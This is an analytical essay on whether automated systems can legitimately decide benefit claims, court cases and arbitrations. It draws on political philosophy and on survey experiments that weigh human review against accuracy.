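Suppose a caseworker in the invented benefits agency tosses a coin instead of reading a file, and the coin happens to give the right answer. The claimant gets what the law promised her, but the caseworker had authority only to assess the claim, not to gamble on it. The coin's only fault might be that it would get about half of all claims wrong, so a case in which errors fall shows more clearly that legitimacy requires more than accuracy. If hackers took over the agency's computers and installed a system that made 3,000 errors a year instead of 6,000, fewer claimants would suffer, but the hackers would have no more right to decide claims than they had before the break-in.

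Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the example of someone who would manage a friend's money better than the friend does. The friend has a good reason to ask for advice, but the adviser has no right to take over the bank account. The philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of thinking that knowing better gives someone the right to decide the "expert/boss fallacy", as Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Someone with the right to decide can also be wrong. A court's mistaken ruling normally binds the parties until a higher court overturns it, whereas the hackers' correct refusals bind nobody.

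If the hackers rightly refuse a claim, the claimant herself may have little to complain about. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that unauthorised power also wrongs the whole political community, which has a right to determine who exercises power over its members. Appeals cannot remedy that wrong, because few people appeal against a correct decision.

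Illegitimate power can do enough good to justify leaving it in place. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, where the regime had no right to rule but had good reason to enforce laws against murder. Police who discovered the hackers' system might reasonably let it run until the agency had copied it. Illegitimacy counts heavily against a procedure, but a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh it for a while.

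Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that someone has the right to decide for others, and that belief can be mistaken. The public thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think people are especially likely to make this mistake about automated systems, because companies keep them secret, they look objective, and people stop questioning whatever they use every day. By contrast, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats acceptance as part of legitimacy, so a system can improve results and still be illegitimate if the people under it do not regard its rule as rightful. Acceptance matters in practice because people cooperate with institutions they accept, but it is not enough by itself, since an agency could then make a fraud legitimate by hiding it.

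### Consent and democratic authorisation

An institution can acquire the right to decide for people by getting their consent. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that this rarely works for important automated decisions, because valid consent requires that people be informed and have a reasonable alternative. A disability claimant, for example, cannot take her claim to another state. Poor people usually have the fewest alternatives, so an institution that relied on consent would be most likely to impose systems on them without valid consent.

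Democratic authorisation does not need each person's agreement. Citizens have an equal say in choosing a parliament, and the parliament decides who may make decisions for others. It can also delegate decisions to a rule. If a law pays a fixed sum to everyone over 80, officials have nothing to judge, and nobody thinks this makes the payments illegitimate. Legislatures also delegate to central banks and regulators. Rost argues that this works because the legislature can monitor these bodies, assess their performance and take the power back.

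A parliament could therefore delegate benefit claims to a system, but it would know less about what it was approving, because members can read an age limit before they vote on it and nobody can read a learned model in the same way. Members can still vote on the system's purpose, the evidence it may use, how many errors are tolerable and how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful award. If they leave these choices open, someone without the authority to decide will make them. Stone and Mittelstadt object that the company behind the COMPAS risk scores gained influence over detention decisions that had previously belonged to the state. Lazar adds that its chief executive could affect decisions in dozens of places at once by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness.

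Lazar also gives the example of digital platforms. Governments made them immune from liability for pirated material if they removed it promptly. The platforms built software to find it, and because removing too much costs them less than removing too little, they also remove material that the law allows. In effect, they have rewritten copyright law without authorisation.

Authorisation also has to be public. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 residents at random as litter constables, tells only them and keeps no record. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up litter cannot show that she was chosen, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority. A benefits agency that quietly adopted a system under a general power to "manage claims" would have a similar problem. Green's proposal for public approval before use would solve it without requiring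 a caseworker to look at each claim.

### Reasons that people could accept

Some philosophers think power must be not only authorised but also justifiable to the people under it. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials reasonable citizens could accept, for reasons that do not depend on any one religion or philosophy. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that such reasons can settle the details of an automated system. These reasons might rule out treating claimants differently by race, but reasonable people will still disagree about how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one wrongful award, and they need a vote to settle it.

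Lazar makes a more practical demand, that a reasonably competent citizen be able to find out whether power is being used properly. The institution must be able to explain how its system decides, but it need not send everyone an explanation of every decision. Lazar compares a community that relies on an opaque model to a man who makes every choice by horoscope and, by luck, does well. The man is less in charge of his life than someone who made the same choices and understood why they were right.

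An accurate system, unlike a horoscope, does not succeed by luck. People take medicines that trials have shown to work even when nobody knows how they work. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), another version of Lazar's argument, accepts that trials can make opacity tolerable in medicine but denies that this applies widely. A patient and her doctor usually agree on what counts as success, but in a benefits agency, what counts as a correct award is partly a political choice. Citizens should be able to object to that choice, and they cannot see it from an accuracy figure.

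### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an account of authority that seems to favour the more accurate system. *The Service Conception* sets out its conditions, which come to roughly this:

1. A person does better at what she already has reason to do if she follows the authority than if she relies on her own judgement.
2. The matter is one on which acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself.
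3. The authority's directives rest on reasons that apply to the people it directs.

A pharmacist has this kind of authority over a patient who wants to avoid a dangerous combination of drugs. Citizens have reason to support people who are too ill to work, and they do this far better by accepting the agency's rulings than by each trying to identify who qualifies. They do better still if the agency's system makes fewer mistakes. The test applies even more directly to caseworkers, who have a duty to decide claims correctly and would do so more often if they simply followed the system. On Raz's view, then, the system may have authority over the caseworkers who are supposed to oversee it, except on claims about rare illnesses, where the caseworkers are more accurate.

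The second condition explains why the skilled investor may not take over a friend's money, since adults have good reason to run their own affairs. It gives less support to having a caseworker decide claims, because nobody needs to decide other people's claims in order to be independent.

People must also be able to know that the authority meets the test. Placani calls this the knowability condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* and regards it as a weakness in Raz's account. For a benefits agency, the condition usefully implies that claimants need a trustworthy record of the model's errors but do not need to understand the model. An agency that kept this record secret could not claim authority on these grounds, however accurate its system was.

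Critics object that the test justifies too much. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Scott Hershovitz argues that it does not explain what makes a democratic government legitimate. A rational and expert dictator could pass it, as could the hackers if they published an honest record of their 3,000 errors. *The Limits of Razian Authority* finds this objection stronger than the complaint that Raz puts no limits on what an authority may command. Raz's test is more convincing on when it makes sense to defer to a system than on who may impose one.

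### Rule by algorithm

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do and understand in public decisions. The argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision procedures must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

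Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf space is free. The workers know why the company does this, but they cannot find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public decisions could become like that. Telling citizens that a system catches more tax evaders would not be enough, because people whom the state coerces should be able to examine the factors the system uses.

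Human-run courts and agencies are already opaque. Few claimants can follow the benefit regulations, and none can see why a caseworker disbelieved them. Danaher accepts that citizens already depend on experts but calls this a compromise we should escape if we can. Each system should therefore be compared with the procedure it replaces. A learned model makes decisions harder to understand when it replaces published criteria, but it may make them easier to understand when it replaces a caseworker's unexplained impressions, provided the agency tests whether the reasons in its letters are the real ones.

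Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only by leading to breaches of duties owed to the public, and that an algorithm does not seem to have such duties. This is a problem for Danaher if the algorithm is the ruler. But the benefits agency owes claimants reasons and a fair procedure whatever tools it uses, so it can breach those duties by choosing a system it cannot explain.

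Danaher does not think human review solves the problem. If nobody can interpret the system, reviewers cannot check it properly, and if only specialists can interpret it, citizens depend on the specialists instead. Compulsory review does not let claimants take part either, so hearings, public votes and published tests better address the worry about algocracy. Danaher also rejects judging a procedure by participation alone, because a procedure that respects everyone but plainly leads to bad decisions is not attractive either.

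### Judges who make law

Judges are the hardest people to replace with software, because some of their decisions make law as well as apply it. In an interview with Fitch, the law professor Tim Wu predicted that courts would come to resemble aircraft with autopilots rather than self-driving cars, with software handling easy cases and people handling those that need discretion. Wu pointed out that both sides in a commercial lawsuit usually think they are right, and that the cases which reach court could often go either way. The quality of a ruling then depends largely on how well it works as a precedent, which counting errors doesn't measure. Wu accepted that people might one day see computer judges as more legitimate than human ones, as they came to trust autopilots and cash machines, but this is a prediction about what people will believe, not about whether computer judges would be legitimate.

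Somebody has to decide which cases are easy enough for a machine. An April 2026 opinion piece in News Arena India warns that a claim for compensation or benefits may look simple on paper but have serious consequences for the claimant, so sorting cases this way could give some people a judge and others a machine. It could also leave the law with fewer cases to develop from, because an unusual argument in a small dispute sometimes first reveals a bad rule.

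Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argues that even judges who work with AI may stop the law from developing. Suppose judges must decide whether doing a few hours' work at home shows that a claimant is fit for a job. They used to say yes in 90 of every 100 cases, so a system trained on those rulings recommends yes. Attitudes then change, and judges deciding alone would now say no in 60 of every 100 cases. If they follow the system in nine out of ten cases where they disagree with it, they say no in only six. The next version of the system will then be trained on rulings with 94 yeses in every 100, up from 90.

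Precedent makes human courts conservative too, and a language model can read arguments for change, so a system need not repeat the majority view. But then the system, or whoever trains it, would choose when the law should change. Citizens tolerate judges making law partly because the judges give public reasons and a legislature can overrule them. A legislature could overrule a system too, but a people that left new questions of law to one would still give up part of governing itself, however good its answers were. This argument applies to few of the agency's 100,000 claims, because most raise no new point of law.

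Supporters of a right to a human judge usually rely on broader arguments. Paar (2026) argues that AI lacks the social skill to find facts, the legal skill to assess them and the ability to justify a ruling, and that these are differences in kind from human intelligence. Resting a right on these claims is risky because language models now handle many such tasks and improve every year. Aytekin, replying to the legal philosopher Gerald Postema, questions such a sharp contrast between human and machine reasoning because lawyers have long predicted outcomes from past cases. This answers only part of Postema's argument, because even if lawyers can predict what the highest court will do, the court itself cannot settle a case by predicting its own ruling.

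Farooqui (2026), in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge*, argues that the right to a fair trial in European and international human rights law already implies a human judge, and that treaties or constitutions should make this explicit. The European Convention on Human Rights dates from 1950, when nobody needed to specify that judges were human, and the European Court of Human Rights has not yet had to decide whether they must be. Farooqui cites the UN's expert on judicial independence, Margaret Satterthwaite, who holds that the right to an independent tribunal "requires access to a human judge". Lefley, in *AI in the Courtroom*, bases a similar reading on human dignity and protection from dehumanisation.

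The argument from independence, which Farooqui takes from Marcin Górski, concerns legitimacy most directly. A government that dislikes a judge's rulings cannot normally change how she thinks overnight, but whoever controls an AI judge could change it between one case and the next. A court could prevent this by keeping the same version of the model for several years. That would make Crootof's problem worse, because the model would miss whatever changed during those years.

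### Machine arbitrators and small claims

Crootof's article opens with 2019 press reports that Estonia was building a "robot judge" for claims of up to €7,000. The Estonian government later said it had no such project and was only exploring digital tools to make its courts more efficient.

Arbitration has gone further. Arbitrators are private decision-makers who get their authority from an agreement between the parties, and courts enforce their awards. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who argue only on paper (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, and both sides must choose to use it (Mayer Brown, 2025). It reads the submissions, identifies the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award (Gorer, *AI Arbitration*, 2026).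 A named human arbitrator can then amend and sign the draft, so the tool does not yet decide alone. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) gives projected savings of 20 to 35 per cent in time and 30 to 50 per cent in cost.

Consent is a much stronger justification here than in a benefits office, because two construction companies can take legal advice, compare the tool with a human arbitrator and refuse it. If both prefer a fast decision with a slightly higher risk of error, it is hard to see whom they wrong. A small subcontractor with no money for ordinary arbitration has less choice, though a cheap procedure may be the only one it can afford.

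An award also needs a court to enforce it. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, concludes that the present Federal Arbitration Act does not allow American courts to enforce awards made without human involvement, and suggests reforms that would require informed consent, explanations and meaningful court review. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, asks the same question about English law and argues that adjudication is a human practice of responsible judgement. On this view, better technology would not settle the matter, because the state would still be enforcing a ruling for which no judge took responsibility. A legislature could decide otherwise, but the parties' consent alone cannot oblige the state to enforce whatever they agree to.

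### What a formal signature adds

In Britain a bill becomes law only when the monarch assents, and no monarch has refused since 1708. The assent marks the end of a process in which an elected parliament makes the decisions, and people don't think a law's legitimacy depends on the monarch judging it to be good. A caseworker's signature on a refusal could work the same way if parliament had authorised the system and wanted an official to certify that the agency had followed the proper steps.

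If parliament required an official to decide each claim, the signature of a caseworker who approves 200 files a day hides the fact that the agency has disobeyed the law. On Raz's test, her signature adds no legitimacy because it cannot improve on the automated system's record.

In two experiments with 7,651 participants, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, found that the gap in perceived fairness between algorithms and human decision-makers disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. Among Black liberals, the gap only narrowed. An agency that wants public acceptance therefore has an incentive to keep human review but cut the time its caseworkers spend on each file.

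## What people say they prefer, and how much accuracy they would give up

Public acceptance might be a reason to keep caseworkers in the benefits agency even if their review adds nothing to the agency's right to decide. Many people say they want a human involved. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a 2023 Pew survey in which most Americans were against giving AI the last word on whom to hire, and roughly two in three said they would not want to apply for a job if AI helped to choose among the applicants. But someone who assumes that AI makes more mistakes than a manager has a good reason to object to it, even if she doesn't mind who decides. To find out how much accuracy people would give up for a human decision, researchers have to tell them how accurate each option is.

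### How a conjoint experiment measures a trade-off

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two options, each described by a short list of features that a computer sets at random. The benefits agency could show claimants pairs of procedures, varying who decides (a caseworker or the system) and the share of qualifying people wrongly refused (5, 10 or 15 per cent). Over thousands of choices, the procedures with a caseworker would have about the same average error rate as the others. If claimants still chose them more often, the reason would have to be the caseworker, or something claimants assumed about caseworkers.

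The effect of a feature is the difference between how often people choose options with it and how often they choose options without it. If having a caseworker raises a procedure's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, and each extra percentage point of wrongful refusals lowers it by 3, then on average a caseworker makes up for four extra points of wrongful refusals.

That average may not describe anybody. Suppose 40 in 100 claimants always choose the caseworker, and the other 60 choose whichever procedure makes fewer errors, or the system when the error rates are equal. If the caseworker has the lower error rate in a third of the comparisons, she gets all 40 choices from the first group and an average of 20 from the second, or 60 per cent overall. Yet most claimants would choose the system at equal accuracy. To have a caseworker, 40 would accept any number of extra errors and 60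 would accept none, so no claimant would accept a few but refuse more.

The choices are also hypothetical, so someone who picks the slower, less accurate procedure does not have to live with the result.

### Judges and bank managers against algorithms

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, surveyed 9,030 American adults in mid-2022. Each respondent considered either bail or bank loans and made ten choices between two deciders. Some respondents always chose between a human and an algorithm. Respondents considering bail saw how many released defendants went on to commit a crime, and how many low-risk white and minority defendants each decider had wrongly kept in jail. Those considering loans saw the equivalent figures for defaults and wrongful refusals.

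People chose a judge over an algorithm for bail decisions about 54 times in 100, a margin of 7.6 percentage points, even though the two performed equally well on average. For loans, the margin was 4.3 points. People were equally likely to choose either for bail when the crime rate under the algorithm was 8 points lower than under an otherwise identical judge. No improvement in how equally the algorithm treated white and minority defendants was enough to close the gap.

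The table shows how much each measure affected people's choices, across all the pairs in the survey. The figures for a single point come from Bansak and Paulson, and multiplying them by the range of numbers people saw gives the other columns:

| Fall in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) | Bail, per point | Bail, over the full 40 points | Loans, per point | Loans, over the full 10 points |
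|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes or defaults | 1.1 | 44 | 4.3 | 43 |
| Wrongful decisions against minority people | 0.8 | 32 | 3.6 | 36 |
| Wrongful decisions against white people | 0.6 | 24 | 2.6 | 26 |
| Gap between the two groups | 0.2 | 8 | 0.8 | 8 |

A point on the default rate counted about four times as much as a point on the crime rate, but the default rates shown covered a range only a quarter as wide, so going from the best number to the worst had almost the same effect in both settings. People may have judged each number by whether it was high or low among those they had seen. If so, the 8 points they would give up for a human judge shouldn't be applied to an agency whose procedures differ by one or two points. For loans, a rough calculation from the average effects suggests that people would be indifferent between a manager and an algorithm with a default rate only about one point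 lower.

The preference for humans came mostly from people who thought humans did the job better. About 40 per cent of those who chose between a judge and an algorithm believed that in real life judges were both fairer and better at keeping crime down, and they chose the judge 63 per cent of the time. The 33 per cent who believed this of algorithms chose the algorithm 56 per cent of the time. But Bansak and Paulson asked about these beliefs after people had chosen, so some may have given answers that fitted their choices.

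People's choices also differed from their stated priorities. Asked directly about bail, 26 per cent put equal error rates for white and minority defendants first, and 20 per cent put a low rate of wrongful detention first. But the gap in error rates between the groups had the least effect on their choices. They may have wanted to give a respectable answer when asked directly, or they may support equality in principle but less strongly when it means giving up something else.

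### Job seekers choosing for themselves

Wang and colleagues put the choice to people whom such systems might judge. In 2026 they asked 1,919 Americans who were looking for work which of two hiring systems they would rather have evaluate them, eight times each. The systems wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. The AI either decided alone, screened applicants before a human chose among the rest, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The systems also varied in whether they offered an explanation, an opt-out to a human from the start, a human review after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias. The effects were:

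| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |
| A human decides, with AI screening or suggestions, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| Appeal to a human after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Opt-out to a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

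Involving a human affected choices about as much as preventing the wrongful rejection of 20 qualified applicants in every 100. Wang and colleagues warn against reading such comparisons as the rate at which people would trade accuracy for human involvement. The figures would look similar if half of the applicants considered only who decided and the other half considered only the error rate, even though nobody would be trading one for the other.

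The experiment also tested whether applicants want procedures only because they correct errors. Suppose an appeal reverses half of all wrongful rejections. It then saves 5 in 100 qualified applicants if the system wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them, and 15 in 100 if it wrongly rejects 30 per cent. Someone who cared only about correction should value the appeal three times as much in the second case. If choices had followed that value exactly, the effect of an appeal would have risen by about 16 points between the lowest error rate and the highest.

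The effects of the appeal, the opt-out and the audit barely changed with the error rate. The researchers could rule out a change of more than 3 points in either direction for the appeal and the opt-out, and of more than 5 points for the audit. The audit result is weaker evidence, because 5 points is most of the audit's effect. The effect of human involvement was 28.5 points at the lowest error rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest. The apparent drop depends on the statistical method, but there was no sign of the rise we would expect if people wanted humans involved to correct errors.

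Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value procedures partly for their own sake. That agrees with the experiment in which students valued a chance to speak even after the decision was made, but other explanations are possible. Applicants may doubt that an employer with a poor system would handle appeals well, or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate implies.

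They may also have counted the features marked "available" without working out how they interact. The opt-out to a human gives some reason to suspect this, because it should matter most where AI decides alone, yet it had the same effect where a human already made the decision. If applicants counted features like this, every procedure would have a steady effect even if they cared only about errors. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people don't calculate precisely how many errors an appeal would fix, but weaker evidence that they value the appeal for itself.

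An opt-out lets applicants have a human decide their own case, yet it had less than half the effect of having a human decide every case. Applicants may fear that an employer would hold the request against them, or they may think nobody should have to ask. The study cannot distinguish these reasons. It also described every safeguard as free and did not specify its quality, although a real appeal takes time and may fail. Participants came from an online panel and had to choose one of the two systems, whereas a real applicant could look elsewhere.

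### Observers and people with a case of their own

Job seekers cared much more about having a human decide than people choosing judges and bank managers did. Personal involvement is a plausible explanation, but the studies also differ in subject, date and design, so the comparison does not prove it. Someone choosing a judge for other people's cases may think mainly about crime in her city, and an overall rate is the right measure of that. An applicant gets a single decision about herself, and the way it is made also affects her.

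The best evidence on this concerns welfare. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In two of them, participants rated on a scale from 0 to 100 whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program that decided faster but often wrongly rejected more claims. For each week saved, Americans accepted on average a rise of about 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections, and British participants accepted a rise of 5. People will evidently give up accuracy for speed as well as for human contact.

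Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by 5.9 points on the scale in the American study and 5.7 in the British one. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, British participants slightly preferred the public servant, with an average of 45.4. British non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Having claimed other benefits in the past, or knowing a claimant, made no detectable difference. Claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost perfectly.

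Dong and colleagues also told some of the British participants that claimants could ask a human for redress. This made no significant difference to their willingness to accept the AI, whereas the option to appeal mattered a good deal to the job seekers. Perhaps people assume they can challenge any welfare decision, whether a human or an AI makes it. The job seekers saw systems with and without an appeal side by side, which would have made the lack of one obvious.

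Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, found no difference between what people wanted for themselves and what they wanted for the public. But their 1,598 American participants only imagined that a decision affected them, and the non-claimants in Dong and colleagues' studies were poor at imagining a claimant's position. Participants read about decisions on police patrols, school places and where to settle refugees, and rated the fairness of one procedure from 1 to 7:

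| Who decides | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.89 |
| A human who always makes her own analysis as well as using the machine's | 5.20 |
| A human who usually relies on the machine | 4.84 |
| The machine alone | 4.64 |

People rated the machine combined with a thorough human highest partly because they expected it to be more accurate. Expected accuracy did not explain the low rating of the machine alone, because participants thought it about as accurate as a human alone. Beliefs about performance may account for most of the preference for human judges and bank managers, but some dislike of fully automated decisions seems to remain even when people expect no more mistakes than from a human. The dislike is mild, since even the machine alone scored above the middle of the scale.

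### People who choose the machine

Some people prefer an algorithm when their own money is at stake. Chugunova and Luhan's *Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment with 212 participants, nearly all students. Most of them earned tokens through luck, effort and talent, then chose whether a person or an algorithm would divide each pair's earnings fairly. The algorithm drew on 506 people's views of what was fair. More than 60 per cent of choices went to the algorithm. The proportion was the same whether or not the human could favour people who shared her taste in paintings, so a fear of bias does not seem to explain the preference.

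Afterwards, though, participants rated the human's decisions about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale, allowing for how much they had won or lost. They may have preferred the judgement of several hundred people to that of one stranger, and then found the result colder than they expected. The algorithm was also less consistent, with about 13 per cent of its decisions following no recognisable principle of fairness, compared with 3 per cent of the human ones. Participants strongly disliked such decisions whoever made them. The experiment shows that people can choose one kind of decision-maker in advance and be more content with the other later. An agency that wanted to respect people's preferences would have to decide whether to follow their initial choice or their later judgement.

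Some of what people want from a human decision may not require a human. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose between equally accurate kinds of AI. In 5 of 16 areas, including bail and the allocation of medical care, a clear majority preferred AI that reasons as a thoughtful person would and reports its reasoning truthfully. The survey was a small pilot, but it suggests that people want a caseworker partly because they want reasons they recognise.

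People usually choose accuracy when it conflicts with explainability. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Participants thought it important that an AI's decisions be explainable, whether the AI was right 60 or 90 per cent of the time, and they cared more about this when the stakes were high or the AI was distributing something scarce, such as vaccines. But when they placed a slider between a perfectly accurate AI that nobody could explain and a perfectly explainable one that was not accurate at all, they leaned towards accuracy, especially when the stakes were high. The researchers accept that defining accuracy in terms of mistakes may have encouraged this. The extremes were also unrealistic, since an AI that is always wrong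 would be of little use however well it explained itself.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who spent five days on the question. Jurors preferred accuracy for healthcare. In other settings they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more, partly because people can use an explanation to improve their prospects. A rejected job applicant can use the reasons to prepare for the next application, whereas a patient mainly needs the right diagnosis. A benefits claimant needs the right decision but can also use the reasons to appeal.

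### Patients in different countries

Patient surveys are mostly about AI that assists a doctor, and the answers are fairly favourable. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025) reports that 62 per cent of more than 12,600 patients felt positive about hospitals using AI to help with diagnosis. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (2025) reviews nine studies that compared AI alone, a doctor alone and the two together. Most patients preferred the combination, although some would trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate.

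*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026) describes an experiment in which Longoni and colleagues offered people a free diagnosis of their stress. When the diagnosis was to come from a human, 40 per cent signed up, compared with 26 per cent when it was to come from a computer, although the stated accuracy was identical. Chen and Cui found that American adults who read that a doctor used AI trusted the doctor less and were less inclined to seek the doctor's care. People may be more enthusiastic about AI when asked about hospitals in general than when considering their own appointment.

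Patients may accept worse information to keep a human doctor. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (2025), people going through a consultation about consent to surgery preferred a human doctor with poorer information to an AI with much better information but no human contact. They may have wanted a doctor they could question and who would take responsibility, so their preference does not show that they would also accept a less accurate diagnosis.

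### What preferences can prove

Preferences that rest on mistaken beliefs give weak support to compulsory human review. If a claimant wants a caseworker only because she wrongly thinks caseworkers make fewer mistakes than the system, requiring review would work against her, and it would be better to tell her the error rates. She might reasonably distrust the agency's figures, in which case the agency should let outsiders check them.

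Preferences also change. In the multinational survey, 80 per cent of patients who called themselves AI experts felt positive about its use in diagnosis, compared with 46 per cent of those who said they knew nothing about it. Knowledge may make people more favourable, or people who already favour AI may be more likely to learn about it. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2025), an Australian experiment on women's choices, notes that few participants knew that two radiologists already read each scan, and that earlier research had found attitudes changing after people received information or discussed the subject. Bansak and Paulson's survey took place months before ChatGPT appeared, so many of its participants had probably never talked to a capable AI. Changes in preference are not always improvements, because people can also get used to being treated badly.

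People also disagree about how much accuracy to give up, and their views differ by party. Republicans favoured the human judge by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (2025) reports a similar split over trading accuracy for fairness. Democrats preferred the fairer algorithm unless it lost 20 per cent of its accuracy, while Republicans never preferred it and were indifferent when it lost only 5 per cent.

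Even a stable, informed and unanimous preference would not show that an institution owes people what they want. If most litigants wanted a judge of their own religion, courts would still have no duty to supply one. Indifference does not cancel a duty either: telling British participants about a route to redress did not make them noticeably more favorable to the AI, but that does not mean the government may abolish welfare appeals.

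Most of these experiments asked people which decider or system they would choose, and a preference about one's own case is different from support for a rule. The answers support letting people opt out of automated decisions at least as well as they support compulsory human review, which would impose a caseworker on the third or so of people who expect an algorithm to do better.

### Why preferences still matter

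The job seekers saw the stated error rate every time they chose, and many still wanted a human. A claimant who knows the error rates and still wants a caseworker is not making a factual mistake. If the extra risk falls on her, she has a strong claim to take it, just as a patient may refuse the operation with the best survival rate. An agency can respect such a choice without agreeing that it is wise, but to do so it must also let other claimants choose the system.

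Citizens also have a say in questions that evidence cannot settle, such as how to balance wrongful refusals against wrongful awards and how much to spend on caseworkers. If most people want to pay for human attention, officials are not entitled to ignore them just because some philosophers find their reasons unpersuasive. This argument is stronger for spending than for errors, because the wrongful refusals a majority accepts may fall on a minority who claim benefits.

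Preferences can affect results too. Suppose again that human review raises wrongful refusals from 4,000 to 4,500 among 50,000 people who qualify. If more than about 540 of them, just over 1%, did not claim because a machine would judge them, more qualified people would go without money under the automated system than under review. Dong and colleagues raise this worry about welfare claimants who fear false accusations of fraud. The stress diagnosis example shows that the effect can be large, at least when the offer is minor enough to turn down. Wang and colleagues cite work by Sele and Chugunova, who found that putting a human in the loop made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate.

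The agency could measure this by running the two procedures in different regions and comparing how many people claim. But people may claim without accepting the procedure. Among the job seekers, 7.8 per cent doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it, and people who need benefits have even less choice. The agency would also have to ask claimants directly, because most respondents in a poll of the whole population would be non-claimants, who tend to overestimate how willing claimants are to let a machine decide.

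## Deciding how much human involvement is justified when the values conflict

The benefits agency can ask claimants what they want, but it still has to decide what to do when hearings, reasons and human attention lead to more wrong decisions. It could settle that conflict in four ways:

1. Accuracy first: the agency uses the procedure whose errors do the least harm, and a hearing or a human reviewer counts only if it improves results.
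2. Process limits: the agency owes everyone certain kinds of treatment, such as a decision by a person, and no gain in accuracy justifies withholding them.
3. Weighing: accuracy and process both count, and a large enough gain in one makes up for a loss in the other.
4. A floor: every procedure must include a short list of process rights, and the agency uses the most accurate procedure that does.

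A floor is itself a set of limits, but a short one, and accuracy settles everything above it.

### The case for each, and where it fails

The philosopher Alex London argues that medicine should put accuracy first. If hospitals prefer a tool they can explain to a more accurate one, some patients' diseases go undiagnosed and others have unnecessary tests. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, replies that people who argue this way often count the system's errors when they should count errors in the final decisions. In one experiment, participants used a system that was right 86 per cent of the time to help them judge whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than people without help, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. This is a good reason to measure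 final decisions, but it does not refute the argument for putting accuracy first, because the most accurate choice here would be to let the system decide alone.

Putting accuracy first fails people when reviewers are not good at correcting mistakes. If the agency's reviewers cannot tell sound appeals from unsound ones, appeals raise its errors from 6,000 to 6,240, and an agency that counted wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals equally would abolish appeals. A woman who could prove that the agency had read another patient's records instead of hers would then have no way to appeal. The agency could justify keeping appeals by giving wrongful refusals more weight, but her right to appeal would still depend on how many other people appealed without good grounds.

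Most people would object to convicting a defendant without a trial, even if the system that found him guilty had never made a mistake. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues that people should keep the final say, or at least review decisions, in credit, health care, employment, criminal justice and access to essential services. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Canada's federal government requires a person to make the final decision when a system falls in one of its two highest impact levels. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and Hossain (2026) found that 777 participants also preferred human decisions in three of four scenarios.

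The problem with a strict limit is that it applies however good the system becomes. Suppose the agency's system improves until it gets only 100 claims wrong a year, while caseworkers still correct a quarter of its errors and wrongly overturn about 2.7 per cent of its right answers. Compulsory review would then leave about 2,730 wrong decisions, 27 times as many as the system would make alone. Caseworkers might learn to overrule it less often, but the more they deferred to it, the less sense it would make to say that a person was deciding.

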